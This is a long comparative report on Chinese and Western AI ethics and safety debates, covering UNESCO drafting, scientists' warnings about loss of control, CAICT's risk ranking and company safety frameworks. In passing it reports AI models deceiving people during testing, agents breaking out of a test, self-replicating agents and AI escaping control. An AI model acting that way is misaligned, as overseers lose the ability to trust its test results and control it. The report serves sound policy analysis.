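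Jiang did not record which scandals the scholars cited or whether they criticised a government. Surveillance came up in the Chinese writing that Jiang read beforehand, but it was not one of the 29 topics. Nobody seems to have repeated Zhu's count of scandals, so it is unknown whether Chinese scholars still cite mostly foreign ones. A new count would have plenty of material, since Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, found 151 new articles on AI ethics in CNKI for the first half of 2025.

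The usual Western comparison is a 2019 count by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of 84 ethics guidelines, mostly from Western countries and international bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68 and privacy in 47. Transparency was the most common principle in the guidelines but ranked last among Zhu's ten problems, partly because committees writing guidelines tend to include every principle they can think of, while a scholar picks a subject. Both groups largely neglected the environment and solidarity.

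Chinese and Western writers also mean different things by fairness. According to Roytburg and Miller, English-language ethics research is concerned with systems that perpetuate historical injustices, which in practice often means those involving race and sex. The Chinese scholars in Zhu's sample mentioned sexist or racist AI mostly in passing and wrote more about pricing, unequal access and monopolies. Official principles differ in the same way. *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, by Fung, shows that the EU's expert guidelines single out gender, ethnicity and disability, while those of China's national expert committee refer to regional disparities and upgrading all industries.

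### Is Chinese ethics less centred on humans?

Many writers trace such differences to culture. The most interesting version of this argument is that Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought never set humans as far above the rest of the world as Western thought did. On this view, ethicists drawing on these traditions would ask how people and machines can live well together, rather than how people can keep machines in their service, as Western ethicists do.

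Zeng Yi, the Academy of Sciences professor who warned the UN about extinction, put this into practice as the lead author of the 2019 *Beijing AI Principles*, which call for "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and AI. In an interview that Zhu quotes, he called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted". He said they neglect nature and will be inappropriate if AI systems ever become conscious or become moral agents, in which case people would have to change as well as the machines.

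Song Bing, who edited a volume in which Chinese philosophers discuss AI, proposes harmony and compassion as basic values. Harmony in this sense leaves room for disagreement. Di Toro cites a saying of Confucius that the noble person is in harmony with others without conforming to them, and the philosopher Li Chenyang's view that harmony is a process that needs tension. The idea of compassion comes from Mahayana Buddhism. Song thinks the three traditions also explain why people in China fear intelligent machines less than Westerners do. Di Toro finds some of this contrast in official texts. The EU's guidelines give humans a "moral status of primacy", while a 2022 Chinese position paper does not.

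Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, takes the cultural explanation further. The European principles demand that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese ones ask developers to remove prejudice as far as possible. She reads the first as a Kantian duty and the second as a Confucian ideal to strive for. She also attributes China's softer treatment of state access to personal data to a tradition of trusting the heads of family and state. In a longer paper with Hubert Etienne, *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), she warns against mistaking similar-sounding principles for consensus. Cai and Yin of Fudan University draw the same contrast between Confucian ethics and liberalism in *Cultural and Ethical Foundations of AI Governance Divergence* (2025).

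The warning about similar words is sound, but the explanation by culture has several problems. One is that Chinese thinkers disagree among themselves. Zhu found one school that questions human-centred ethics and another that defends it. Outside the universities, *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) also found a broad range of concerns. The government's 2021 ethics code mentions harmony between humans and computers, but it also calls for "people-centered" AI and makes humans ultimately responsible.

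Similar ideas also appear in the West. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian whom Di Toro discusses, imagines humans and "machina sapiens" becoming wise together, which is close to Zeng's idea of symbiosis. Chinese scholars of AI ethics cite Western philosophers very often, so it is hard to tell which parts of their arguments draw on Confucius.

The tradition has not been constant either. Fung herself recounts that Chinese reformers rejected Confucian values in 1919, that these values came under attack again during the Cultural Revolution, and that later leaders revived the "harmonious society" as a national identity. If leaders can promote or drop a tradition, their policy may explain as much as the tradition does.

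Laws and institutions often explain the same facts more directly. Fung contrasts Europe's strict duties with Chinese self-discipline, but neither of the two documents she compared was binding. The Chinese scholars in Zhu's review wanted laws, and China has passed many. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, classified 37.9 per cent of the regulatory approaches in Chinese policy documents as binding legislation. Fung also wrote that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access to their data, but citizens such as Lao who objected to it had their posts deleted. The neglect of ethnic bias may also have a political cause. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, so a scholar who takes up the subject soon has to write about the police.

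Cultural explanations also risk fitting any finding. Jiang attributes Chinese scholars' emphasis on security to Confucian concern for stability, and their growing interest in privacy and fairness to the Confucian ideal of harmony, but Confucianism could also have explained a loss of interest in privacy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng and colleagues argued in 2020 that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to real disagreements about values, undermine trust between the two sides. Culture is a good guide to the vocabulary of Chinese ethics and to some of its deeper questions, such as what people might owe a conscious machine, but it does little to explain why so few scholars write about the police.

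### How "harmony" left the UNESCO recommendation

The dispute over vocabulary was tested in practice once. In 2020 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed 24 experts to draft the first global recommendation on AI ethics. Zeng was one of them, according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), a page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. He proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value.

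He got much of what he wanted at first. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, included "Living in harmony and peace" as one of its four values. Its preamble listed the "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles" among existing frameworks. Over the following months, 48 member states sent comments, and delegates from 102 countries then negotiated online. By the time they approved UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) in June, the value had a new name and much new wording.

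| Passage | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
| What solidarity tends towards | "consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment" | "care for others and the natural environment" |
| What AI must not undermine | "the safety of human beings" | Also "freedom and autonomous decision-making" |
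| What AI must not threaten | "harmonious coexistence between humans, non-humans, and the natural environment" | "coexistence between humans, other living beings and the natural environment" |
| How to choose an AI method | No mention of surveillance | No use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance" |

The change from "non-humans" to "other living beings" may matter more than the loss of "harmonious", because a machine can be a non-human but not a living being. The new wording therefore excludes AI, which Zeng's idea could have included. The delegates also kept a provision against giving AI systems legal personality, a question that Japan, not China, had asked them to leave open.

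It is unclear who objected to "harmony". Citing an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, Zhu writes that several Asian and African experts and government representatives supported Zeng's proposal, while others could not accept the word or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy. Zhu names no country. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records what Iran, Russia, Singapore and others disliked, but does not mention this dispute. The list of frameworks in its annex omits the Harmonious AI Principles but includes most of the frameworks listed near them in the 2020 preamble.

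The objectors' reasons are unknown. "Harmonious society" was a slogan of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and Chinese internet users have long joked that deleted posts have been "harmonised". A delegate who knew this might well have heard a demand for obedience in "harmony", which Confucian scholars understand as the opposite of conformity. The removal of "consensus" and the addition of "freedom" fit that reading.

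The value was also not purely Chinese. When Britain asked where the paragraph on human interconnectedness came from, the answer, according to the rapporteur's report, was Ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "I am, because we are". According to Zhu's newspaper source, experts from various countries still regarded the surviving line on coexistence as a real gain for non-Western values.

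All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics on 23 November 2021, though following it is voluntary, as the OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The rapporteur recorded reservations from some states, but not from China. The next year CAICT, an institute of China's industry ministry, praised the recommendation as the broadest consensus that governments had reached on AI ethics. A Chinese scholar who wants to argue against mass surveillance can therefore quote a text that the government has accepted, but still needs a journal willing to print the article.

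## How do AI scientists in each place argue about extreme risks?

Prominent AI scientists in China and in Western countries have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control and even wipe out humanity. Others in both places think such warnings are exaggerated or premature. The arguments in the two places overlap a good deal, but Chinese scientists seldom discuss what their own government might do with a very powerful system, and some Chinese skeptics focus more on American motives than on the technology.

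Most of the argument is about AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work as well as people, and superintelligence would do it far better. Many scientists expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. If this happened very fast, it would be an "intelligence explosion".

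### What Chinese scientists fear and propose

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a blog post on three leading researchers, shows that scientists in China do discuss AI's risks. It draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so the scientists were probably not speaking to impress foreigners. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, was therefore wrong to suspect, as he told a congressional hearing in June 2025, that there was "no parallel conversation" about these risks in China.

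Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that machines would be able to surpass the human brain, partly because they could work without rest and improve themselves. He hoped that people would merge with this "superbrain", but admitted that it might turn out to be a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper that traced the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that nobody can control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats the paper as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophe. One co-author, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

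The paper identifies dangers better than it addresses them. Logogram points out that it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult without copying a whole human brain. The paper also uses "consciousness" to mean both a useful ability to learn and a tendency to evade control.

Huang's advice on speed has changed, or at least become less clear. In 2023 he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In 2025 he said that people should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. His own academy has not produced much research on such defences. He has fairly consistently expected AGI around 2045.

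Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, is mainly worried that safety research is falling behind. His "AI-45° Law" says that safety and capability should grow at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph. Zhou and his colleagues also sorted safety methods into three layers. The lowest trains a model to behave acceptably, the middle lets people inspect the model and intervene, and the top has the model examine its own actions and its understanding of human values. Logogram finds the sorting questionable and notes that several items, such as reading a model's internal workings, are still research goals rather than working tools. But Zhou does fund the research he calls for. Concordia AI reports that in March 2026, at the first meeting of the national AI safety standards group he chairs, he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries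 to recognise each other's test results.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found AI research in China in the 1970s, thinks people can lose control of AI before it becomes superintelligent. In 2022 he said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", because nobody can fully explain or steer a neural network. He wants thorough tests at every stage, laws against deliberate misuse, and a "third generation" of AI that combines data with explicit knowledge. He also thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom and so cannot obey completely, a conflict that better engineering may not remove. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress their flaws.

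Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao are more alarmed about the long term. In his 2023 warning to the UN Security Council, Zeng added that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In a 2024 interview, he said it would see humans as humans see ants. At an event with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these statements. It was published by MIRI, an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI had reason to choose the most worried people and statements, but it gives sources for the quotations.

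Zeng also led a report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. It proposes a system centred on the United Nations, with shared safety tests and cross-border early warnings. In an emergency, governments would suspend risky experiments and stop companies from deploying a model. Concordia AI notes that the conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI, which suggests that political leaders had not taken up the proposal.

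Yao has gone further than his 2024 warning that humanity might be eliminated, saying in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". If he is right, Zhang's thorough tests may not be enough, because a model could behave well only while people are testing it. In 2024 Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, helped write an article in *Science* that asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Ya-Qin Zhang had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

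### The Western camps

The best-known Western warnings come from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI. In September 2026 they and 20 others published a paper on the intelligence explosion (summarised for Korean readers by 정, 2026, in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*). Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and a vice-president of Meta. They reported that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in May 2026, up from under 10 per cent in January 2025. They expect AI to automate most complex AI research projects within two years, including projects that take people months.

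In their worst case, people lose control of AI and humanity dies out. They propose that companies report how much of their research they have automated, and that regulators station inspectors inside the companies. A company that failed to meet safety standards would have to slow or suspend development. This is stricter than anything Huang or Zhou has asked for since 2023, and it fits more easily with Zeng's emergency powers. MIRI's researchers find even this too weak, because they think nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone.

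Other Western scientists think the danger is overstated. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." He argues that language models do not really understand the physical world and cannot plan well, and that engineers can build safe objectives into whatever replaces them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread as fast as people and organisations change. Many AI ethicists object that the whole subject distracts from present harms.

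*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how these views divide researchers. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, most of them Western, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

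Eleven people mentioned a shortage of computing power, and five mentioned a shortage of data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles.

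People in the AI companies said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate. Some participants also described pressure on academics to censor themselves. One said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned the fear of losing funding.

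The sample probably makes Western researchers look more worried than they are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and asked participants to recommend others who had thought about the subject. Researchers who find the topic silly had little reason to agree to an hour-long interview. But the interviews took place before most of the automation that Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors describe, and some of the doubters may have changed their minds since.

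The participants also disagreed about remedies. Many disliked "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. A precise threshold, such as a test score, may miss the actual danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Some thought enforcement would require an unacceptable amount of surveillance. Almost all favoured making companies disclose more.

### Why many Chinese experts are less worried

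Some Chinese sceptics trust the state to step in. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. This trust has some basis, because the Chinese government has cut off the internet in whole regions before.

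But someone has to notice the danger before shutting down an AI system, which may be difficult if Yao is right about deception. Chinese companies also release many of their best models for anyone to download, and the Chinese government cannot switch off a copy on a server in another country. China also hasn't settled who would give the order. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, needs explicit legal power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. According to Concordia AI, Zhou would tie this power to strict conditions to prevent abuse.

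Others consider an intelligence explosion irrelevant to their work. Field and colleagues interviewed a professor from China who described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented", more interested in making money than in AI that takes over the world. National policy encourages this focus on applications. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan says that Xi Jinping sees AI as a tool for improving many industries, whereas Americans fit every incident and every solved problem into a story about approaching AGI.

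The professor also reported that people discussing an intelligence explosion on Weibo thought it was impossible or years away. This may be partly because they imagine a different route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden leap in software. Qian links these expectations to each country's resources, since China is strong in robotics but short of advanced chips. A machine that must learn by handling objects would give people more time to react than one that can quickly rewrite its own code.

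This picture of a practical, unexcited China rests on thin evidence, much of it from one professor, and it may already be out of date. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published a map of five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers who can reuse American laboratories' safety work once it is done. That would give them another reason not to worry, though a risky one if the Americans do not solve the problem. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not a superintelligence far beyond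 it.

Suspicion of American motives is probably the reason that has least to do with computer science. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A pause would benefit whoever was ahead when it began, and American companies were ahead.

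Some engineers share this suspicion without doubting the technology. Liu Shengyu writes kernels at DeepSeek, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. In a blog post that spread widely in September 2026, he predicted that AI would match him at this work within a year and said competition left him no choice but to help build it. He also feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority (translated in Irene Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). He trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share it, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He wanted cheap, open models for everyone, which would make the most powerful AI very hard to withdraw.

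Western sceptics also distrust the San Francisco laboratories, but usually accuse them of frightening people to impress investors or keep out smaller competitors. The warnings could be true whatever the laboratories' motives. President Trump has also denounced efforts to restrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China, which fits poorly with the suspicion of a national plot.

### Where CAICT puts loss of control

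CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, has given the clearest Chinese argument for giving extreme risk lower priority. Its November 2025 report on AI safety ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. The table shows the results, as summarised by Concordia AI.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
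| High | High | High | Already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly low | High | High | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited in scope | Not stated | Often still at the trial stage | AI applications in new fields |

CAICT therefore accepts that loss of control could be catastrophic, but ranks it below chatbots that leak data because it does not expect loss of control soon. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

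The method is a sensible way to decide which rules to write this year, but a less convincing guide to which risks matter most. An immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so scoring both likelihood and maturity counts nearly the same fact twice. Multiplying the size of each harm by its probability might put extinction near the top even if it were very unlikely. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors would add that an intelligence explosion could compress years of progress into months, leaving little time to move the risk up the list.

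CAICT's testing priorities match its ranking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu for faults and for misuse in cyberattacks, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. Testers posing as people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The report covers frontier risks more briefly. One of its examples of emerging self-awareness is AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, since programs can exchange efficient codes without being aware of anything.

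The ranking is also a year old. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test, and Xi has spoken publicly about loss of control. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. CAICT could well rank the risk higher in its next report.

### How much research do Chinese groups publish?

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* for 2026 gives the best available count of technical papers on frontier AI safety. The report found 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

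In an earlier edition, from spring 2024, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups. The monthly number of papers has almost quadrupled in about two years, but 57 is the total for a single month, and researchers tend to post papers in bursts before conference deadlines. The count includes unreviewed preprints and does not measure quality.

The subjects that account for the growth are harder to identify. In 2024 the strongest Chinese work was on robustness, meaning whether a model keeps to its rules when someone tries to trick it. Earlier tests had mainly covered toxic language, bias and forbidden content, but newer ones had begun to cover power-seeking and whether models would help with chemical or biological weapons. Few researchers were trying to interpret the inner workings of the largest models.

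The papers Concordia AI has highlighted since then suggest a move towards the problems that worry Zeng and Yao. Its *AI Safety in China #23* describes late-2025 work on agents that copy themselves and on safer models for designing proteins. Its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from 2026, covers research on failures of AI agents, harmful actions that a model disguises as innocent, and interpretability. Editors chose these papers, so they show what Chinese groups work on but not how much they work on each topic.

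The label "safety" also covers some fairly ordinary engineering. The SafeWork programme at Shanghai AI Laboratory includes research on checking AI-written code and reducing false statements, which is useful but has little bearing on superintelligence. It is also unclear whether more papers have made models safer against the gravest risk. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own tests of leading models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

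### Is this debate free because it leaves the state alone?

Chinese scientists can say in public that AI may kill everyone, a more frightening claim than most of those that censors delete. Laypeople can publish it too. In August 2026 the portal Sina Finance ran a column by 余华莘, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"), which explained longtermism, the view that protecting the very long future is a moral priority, and warned that safety measures lag far behind the technology. Any restrictions on the technical and philosophical parts of this debate are loose.

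One explanation is that these warnings, like the other complaints about AI that censors tolerate, do not blame the state. According to Logogram, Chinese intellectuals generally have considerable room to comment where the leadership has not yet settled on a policy, and careful ones avoid contradicting the Party where it has. If so, the scientists' freedom could shrink once the leadership adopts a firm position on superintelligence.

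Lee, who writes for an American think tank on technological competition, asks who would exercise the "human control" of AI that Xi calls for. Six of the 25 researchers in the Western interviews worried that whichever company, country or group first automated AI research would gain too much power. Liu raised the same worry about Anthropic. In the statements described here, Huang, Zhou Bowen, Zhang Bo, Zeng and Yao do not raise it about the Communist Party or the Chinese army. Liu also broke off his post while describing a prosperous communist future because he was "worried this won't clear the censors", so a writer can feel constrained even when praising communism.

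Experts can come closer to criticizing the state in a law journal. Zhou Hui called China's existing AI rules fragmented and poorly enforced, and wanted a law to stop AI from improperly expanding the power of public as well as private bodies. But he wrote only in general terms about future legislation, and his main proposal would strengthen the cabinet.

Researchers in China are also freer to publish than to organise. In a ChinaTalk essay cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino writes that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits can fund work in China only by registering an office or going through a Chinese partner, and most key groups belong to public universities. Even purely technical results can be incomplete. Ding finds in *ChinAI #351* that CAICT's tests have revealed serious risks in Chinese models, but that CAICT withheld the models' names for most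 of the results, so readers cannot tell which products to avoid.

None of this proves that fear keeps Chinese scientists from discussing the state. They may be more interested in machines than in politics, as many Western computer scientists are. The comparison is also uneven, because the Western researchers spoke anonymously, while the Chinese scientists gave speeches and wrote articles under their own names. If many Chinese scientists, answering the same questions anonymously, expressed worry about the concentration of power in government, that would be good evidence that they censor themselves in public.

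A researcher could also test this by collecting posts about AI before censors delete them, as King, Pan and Roberts did, and comparing warnings about loss of control that blame reckless companies with those that blame the government's plan to have AI agents and similar products in use across 90 per cent of the economy's target areas by 2030. If censors deleted far more of the warnings that blame the government's plan, the freedom to give such warnings would depend on whom the author blames.

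Huang and Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter before Beijing had a public position on slowing down AI development, and the foreign ministry has since rejected the idea. If either of them called for a pause again, in Chinese and under their own name, and the text stayed online, it would be the best sign so far that scientists are allowed to contradict the government on this subject.

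## What do AI companies say about risk, and what do they keep quiet?

The leaders of American AI companies often talk about what their technology may do to the world, and their companies publish long documents on its dangers. Chinese founders seldom do, and until late 2026 their companies published little about severe risks. American companies also keep quiet about some things, such as how armies use their models. Several have weakened their promises to stop work if it becomes too dangerous.

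### Why Chinese founders say so little

Elon Musk has predicted that AI and robots will make work optional and money irrelevant. OpenAI has published proposals for industrial policy, and Anthropic has warned that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Wang, the human rights researcher, contrasts them with two Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, tells interviewers he builds humanoid robots because it makes money.

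Yaqiu Wang thinks founders learned this reserve from what happened to others. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days the regulators stopped the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, and he largely withdrew from public view for years. More recently, the authorities barred executives of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, from leaving the country during an investigation into its sale to Meta, which the government then blocked. In Wang's account, founders know that the state lets them build the technology but decides what it is for.

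But neither case involved a remark about AI. Ma attacked regulators, and the Manus executives had sold their company to Americans. A founder could do neither and still warn about superintelligence, as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi do. But people tend to draw broad lessons from others' punishments, and a founder has a company to lose. Liang's record fits this explanation fairly well. He talked at length about artificial general intelligence in interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek became world-famous in January 2025, and the next month he attended a meeting with Xi Jinping, which Ma also attended. He has said very little in public since.

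Some companies also have commercial reasons to say little. The leaders of American laboratories need a grand story about the future to persuade investors to fund years of losses. Companies that sell cheap models and robots have less need for one, though their staff do talk about their products. The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* (2025) rebroadcast a long English interview in which Zixuan Li of Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, discussed the company's culture and its use of open weights (models that anyone can download and run) as a marketing tactic.

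The French company Mistral offers a rough test of the two explanations. Like many Chinese developers, it trails the American leaders and releases open weights. It had also published no full safety framework by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But its leaders talk about extreme risks in public, where they play them down. The company also objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), to letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral's business may therefore explain why it publishes few safety documents, and the same may be true of the Chinese companies. Politics is probably the better explanation for why Chinese founders keep their opinions to themselves, since Mistral's leaders speak publicly despite being in a similar business position, but a single French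 company is weak evidence.

### What the safety documents contain

The largest Western developers publish frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is published with a particular model and reports the test results.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. It released the model anyway, with stronger protection against theft and against users who try to trick the model into breaking its rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that had published such frameworks by December 2025.

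At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks defining intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, not to build a model at all. Eight of them broke the promise to publish, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Law also explains some of the Western companies' openness. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though they still choose most of the commitments in it.

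Companies have weakened some of those promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying it was difficult to act when competitors do not. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

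The main Chinese counterpart is the set of AI Safety Commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024. They pledged to fund safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight and study frontier risks. CAICT then asked them to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI reports that CAICT pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Nobody can enforce either version. In a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

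| Document | Who wrote it | Does it define a danger point? | What should happen there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western frontier frameworks, from 2023 | Each company, for its own models | Yes, though often without numbers | Stronger safeguards; in some earlier versions, a pause |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, 2024 and 2025 | An industry alliance close to CAICT | No specific one | Nothing specified |
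| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yes, with "yellow lines" and "red lines" | More oversight at yellow; possible limits on development or release at red |
| DeepSeek's risk policy, December 2026 | DeepSeek | Partly, by comparison with rival models | A committee decides whether to release the weights |

Of the Chinese frameworks, the Shanghai framework comes closest to the Western ones in detail. For example, one of its red lines is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and it names tests that developers can use to check for this. But it is meant as a template for others, so it does not bind companies that haven't adopted it.

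Individual Chinese companies have published safety work piecemeal. In September 2025 DeepSeek included a safety evaluation with its paper on the R1 model in the journal *Nature*. It had reportedly also tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but did not publish those results. The Future of Life Institute found Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions, and credited Zhipu with some useful systems for handling incidents. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported in its newsletter that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot had limited its Kimi model's use in cyberattacks, and ByteDance had set up a new safety department. These are practical measures, but outsiders cannot tell from them at what point the companies would hold a model back.

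Chinese companies disclose a good deal to the government, because the CAC must assess public chatbots before launch. A company that has satisfied its regulator may see little to gain from telling everyone else. Even these private disclosures include little about the gravest risks. In an interview that Ding recommends, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that China does not require regular attempts to break frontier models' safeguards and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and their prompt reports to the government. A shortage of advanced chips may also contribute, since safety tests need them too, as Graylin and colleagues note.

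### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, much like the Western frameworks. It differs in its focus on open weights. When people use DeepSeek's website, filters on the company's servers can block dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the model gets it without those filters, and DeepSeek cannot take it back. The company will therefore approve online use and open release separately, and will test without the filters every model it plans to release openly.

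Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek assigns a model to one of them separately for each area of risk:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open model available. DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety tests.
- L2: it equals or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee.
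- L3: it equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the committee agrees and an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

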